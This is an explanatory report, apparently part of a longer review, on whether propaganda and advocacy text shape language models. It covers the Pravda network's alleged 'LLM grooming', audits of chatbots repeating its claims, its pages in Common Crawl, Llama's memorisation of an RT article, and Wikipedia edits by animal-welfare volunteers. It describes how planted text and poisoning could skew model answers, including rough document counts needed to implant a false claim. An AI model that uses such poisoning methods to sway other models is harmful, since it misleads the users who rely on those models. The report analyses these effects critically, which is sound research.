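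A developer's choices can also have a much larger effect than text on the web. DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer must follow Chinese regulations, gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions about China.

The models in the paper are now old, but Waight and colleagues write that they replicated the completion test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the study of 37 countries on the newest models available at publication, with results on a companion website. They also warn that a developer could hide the gap between languages, for instance by having the model translate every question into English before answering. The answers would then agree across languages, but any influence of state media on the English answers would remain.

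### The Pravda network

People who speak of deliberate poisoning on the open web usually mean the Pravda network. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea that the European Union has since sanctioned. The network writes little of its own. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), it automatically copies articles from Russian state media and posts from Telegram channels, translates them into more than 80 languages, and publishes them on more than 150 websites. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.)

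The most quoted estimate of the Pravda network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, extrapolated this from a sample in which the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, and thought it was probably too low. Later, Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* put the total since the network began at 5,089,708 articles by 8 August 2025, and ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro Russia Pravda network* put it at more than 5.8 million. The network publishes the same material in many languages, so the number of separate stories must be far smaller.

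Hardly anyone reads these sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were probably aimed at software, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". That is a plausible guess about motive, but a contractor paid by volume would also produce millions of pages that nobody reads.

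#### Two audits with opposite conclusions

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) was the first large test of the network's effect. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it, and the rest did neither. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, which used claims from a network of fake local news sites, 32% of responses repeated the claim.

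NewsGuard's headline figure combines answers to ordinary questions with answers to prompts meant to get a false answer. NewsGuard also counted a response as misinformation if it repeated the false claim with only a warning to be careful.

Some of the false answers clearly came from retrieval. One chatbot repeated a story that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, citing a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, too soon for a developer to have trained and released a model on that article. Most of the others can't be traced to the network. About 151 responses repeated a false claim. Only 56 responses, false or not, linked to a Pravda article with such a claim, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link.

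A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, gave four chatbots 13 prompts, sending each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 responses supported the false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. Nearly all the references came from Microsoft's Copilot and from prompts about details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, where they found Pravda because there was little else to retrieve.

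This explains the references well, but it doesn't rule out an effect of training. A chatbot with search normally cites pages it has just retrieved, so citation counts measure retrieval regardless of what the model learned in training. The references clustered around obscure claims, but training could produce the same pattern, since planted text should also work best where few clean mentions compete with it. Only four of the 21 responses that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to support it. The false claims in the other 17 could have come from other websites, training or hallucination. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't fully exclude hallucination, though they doubt it, because different chatbots made the same mistakes on the same prompts.

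#### Later audits

Four more audits appeared in the second half of 2026. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos studied how five models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked only at subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) asked four AI search assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election in several languages. The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), used software to generate questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

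| Audit | Subject of the questions | Responses | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, with some prompts designed to elicit them | 450 | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | False claims, both well known and obscure | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos | Claims from one Russian outfit | 3,000 | About one in six supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 128 for each of two models | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |
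| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election | 18,263 | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian answers and 4.0% of Latvian ones |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with propaganda narratives |

The choice of questions explains the alarming results of earlier work better than its small scale, which Greene and Shapiro mainly blame. A small sample makes a result less certain but doesn't push it upward, and the audits that found 33.55% and 5% were about the same size. The highest rates come from an audit that picked subjects nobody else had written about, and Greene and Shapiro found even lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine than for questions drawn from propaganda. Someone who asks a chatbot how the war is going is therefore unlikely to get one of the network's stories, but the risk is much higher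 for someone who asks about an obscure rumour they have heard.

The Latvian results fit the data-void explanation less well, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The language of the question made the largest difference, probably because a search in Russian finds the large state-run sites that dominate Russian-language news. Only 1% of the hostile-state citations were to the Pravda network, and the rest were mainly to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share of answers with hostile-state sources also did not rise before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore mostly blame how assistants choose sources, not a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally accurate.

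None of these audits isolates what a model learned in training. A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language comes closer because the models it tested had no web search, according to AI-Radar's *The Challenge of Disinformation and Large Language Models*. The benchmark asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports. Claude models did best, and models from the French company Mistral were in the bottom third.

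With retrieval off, a bad answer must come from the model itself or from the wording of the question. But Mistral's low scores might reflect post-training that does less to teach the model to contradict users, rather than more propaganda in its training data. The narratives also circulate far beyond the Pravda network, and there is no comparable model trained without the network's pages.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

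In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported a more direct search for the network's text in training data. Common Crawl's archives held 37 pages from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Training on Pravda pages probably had very little effect on the English-language answers that NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues gathered in their audits of early 2025. Developers had collected the training data for those chatbots months or years earlier, when Common Crawl had almost nothing from the network's English site. The models may still have seen some of the network's text, because it had other sites and companies run their own crawlers.

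Models trained since then could have learned more. DFRLab expects that so much propaganda in one place "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". By a rough calculation, the effect would be smaller. Olmo 3's first filters kept about 15% of web documents, which would leave about 6,000 of the 40,000 pages before duplicates were removed. Those pages cover thousands of different stories. When Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in a finished model, they usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a single claim before the model began to adopt it. A few dozen pages on one story would rarely be enough, except perhaps if the network repeated the story many times and nobody else covered it.

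The claims can also reach a corpus that contains none of the network's pages, because the network takes its material from larger outlets and other sites copy it. Tilde excluded the network's domains from its training data, but the original articles from Russian state media would have remained if Tilde had not filtered those too.

#### What a model could recite

DFRLab ran the completion test on the base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network had published most of its articles, so the test could not cover Pravda, and the researchers tried older material from other operations instead.

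Given the first sentence of a January 2023 RT article, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The article promoted the false story that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. The model also recited most of a Chinese state television press release about a documentary on the Iraq War. The press release had circulated through Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names.

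The same test found no trace of Reliable Russian News, a site that belonged to the Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that a page in the archive may never reach a model, which is true in general, but the test can't show that it happened here. Meta's filters could have removed the pages, or the model could have trained on all of them without memorizing any word for word. Models mostly reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, and other sites may have copied few of this site's thousands of different articles.

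The other articles on Glassbridge's sites left no trace in the model because their pages load the text by running code in the reader's browser, and the copies that DFRLab checked in Common Crawl were empty. The press releases don't depend on such code, so Common Crawl captured them.

There is strong evidence that Llama memorised the RT article, but no evidence yet that this changed an answer. DFRLab prompted the base model with the article's opening, and a base model continues whatever text it is given. Nobody has shown that an assistant built on this model repeats the claim that the laboratories existed in its answers to users. Llama's training data must also have included many articles that refute the story.

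### Animal welfare on Wikipedia

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a loose group of volunteers who add passages about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. Their additions are factual, cite sources and follow Wikipedia's rules. They could still shift the associations of a model trained on them, because a supermarket's name would appear near criticism of battery cages more often in its training data. In a June 2026 paper, Brazilek and colleagues, who are affiliated with animal welfare research organisations, traced 125 such edits across 115 articles and concluded that the edits had already shaped the leading commercial models.

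Their evidence comes from the two attribution methods described earlier. In the gradient similarity test, they compared the volunteers' passages with other passages from the same articles. The volunteers' passages filled 68.0% of the top five places for questions about animal welfare and 51.7% for other questions about the same companies and people, where chance would give 50%. The other test estimated the effect of removing a document. In each of five training runs, the volunteers had written all ten of the most influential documents for welfare questions, and between four and six of the top ten for other questions.

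The second result came from an easier comparison than the first, although it sounds stronger. The competing documents were random Wikipedia passages with no particular connection to farm animals or the companies in the questions, so almost any text about supermarkets' animal welfare policies should have beaten them.

The ranking of the edits is more informative. Edits with concrete details, such as a dated promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens, tended to have the most influence, while short statements of a politician's position usually had less. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that mentions of a name have little effect unless the text also contains the relevant fact.

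#### The step to commercial models

Brazilek and colleagues ran these tests on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model. They start from a small model trained on about 1 trillion tokens and a large one trained on 15 trillion. They then assume that the developer of the large model gives Wikipedia three times its natural weight and goes through it three times:

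$$\frac{15\text{ trillion}}{3\times3\times1\text{ trillion}}\approx1.7$$

By this estimate, each edit is diluted only 1.7 times as much in the large model, and the range is widened to allow for uncertainty.

The calculation wrongly starts from the small model's trillion pretraining tokens, because the measured effects on perplexity and the removal estimates come from later fine-tuning. In the removal test, the volunteers' passages were 118 of only 236 documents. In the perplexity test, one of the models trained only on those passages. If each passage has 200 tokens (an invented figure), training on all 118 nine times comes to about 212,000 tokens, or 14 in every billion of the large model's training data.

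The backdoor experiments showed that a text's share of the whole corpus isn't the best measure of its influence. But nine exposures to each passage, spread over months of training, are few by any measure. Chang and colleagues' work on forgetting suggests that the model would lose most of what it learned from one exposure before the next.

Brazilek and colleagues respond to the problem of dilution by arguing that newspapers, trade magazines and campaign groups report the same facts, so those facts will appear many times in a large model's training data. This repetition makes the model more likely to learn about a supermarket's broken promise, but it also makes the volunteers' Wikipedia edits less likely to be the cause, since the model would have learned much the same from the other sources without those edits.

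The paper argues that leading models have already seen the edited pages, but a model can learn only from the versions in its developer's snapshot. Olmo 3's Wikipedia data, for example, includes no edits made after March 2023.

The fine-tuning experiment can't settle these questions, because Brazilek and colleagues trained a small model directly on the passages. It became better at predicting similar text, as almost any model would. The paper doesn't show whether a commercial model learned anything from the same passages among trillions of other tokens, or whether its answers about a supermarket changed as a result. The volunteers may well have changed some chatbots' answers without changing the models themselves, since a chatbot that searches the web can read an article the same day it is edited.
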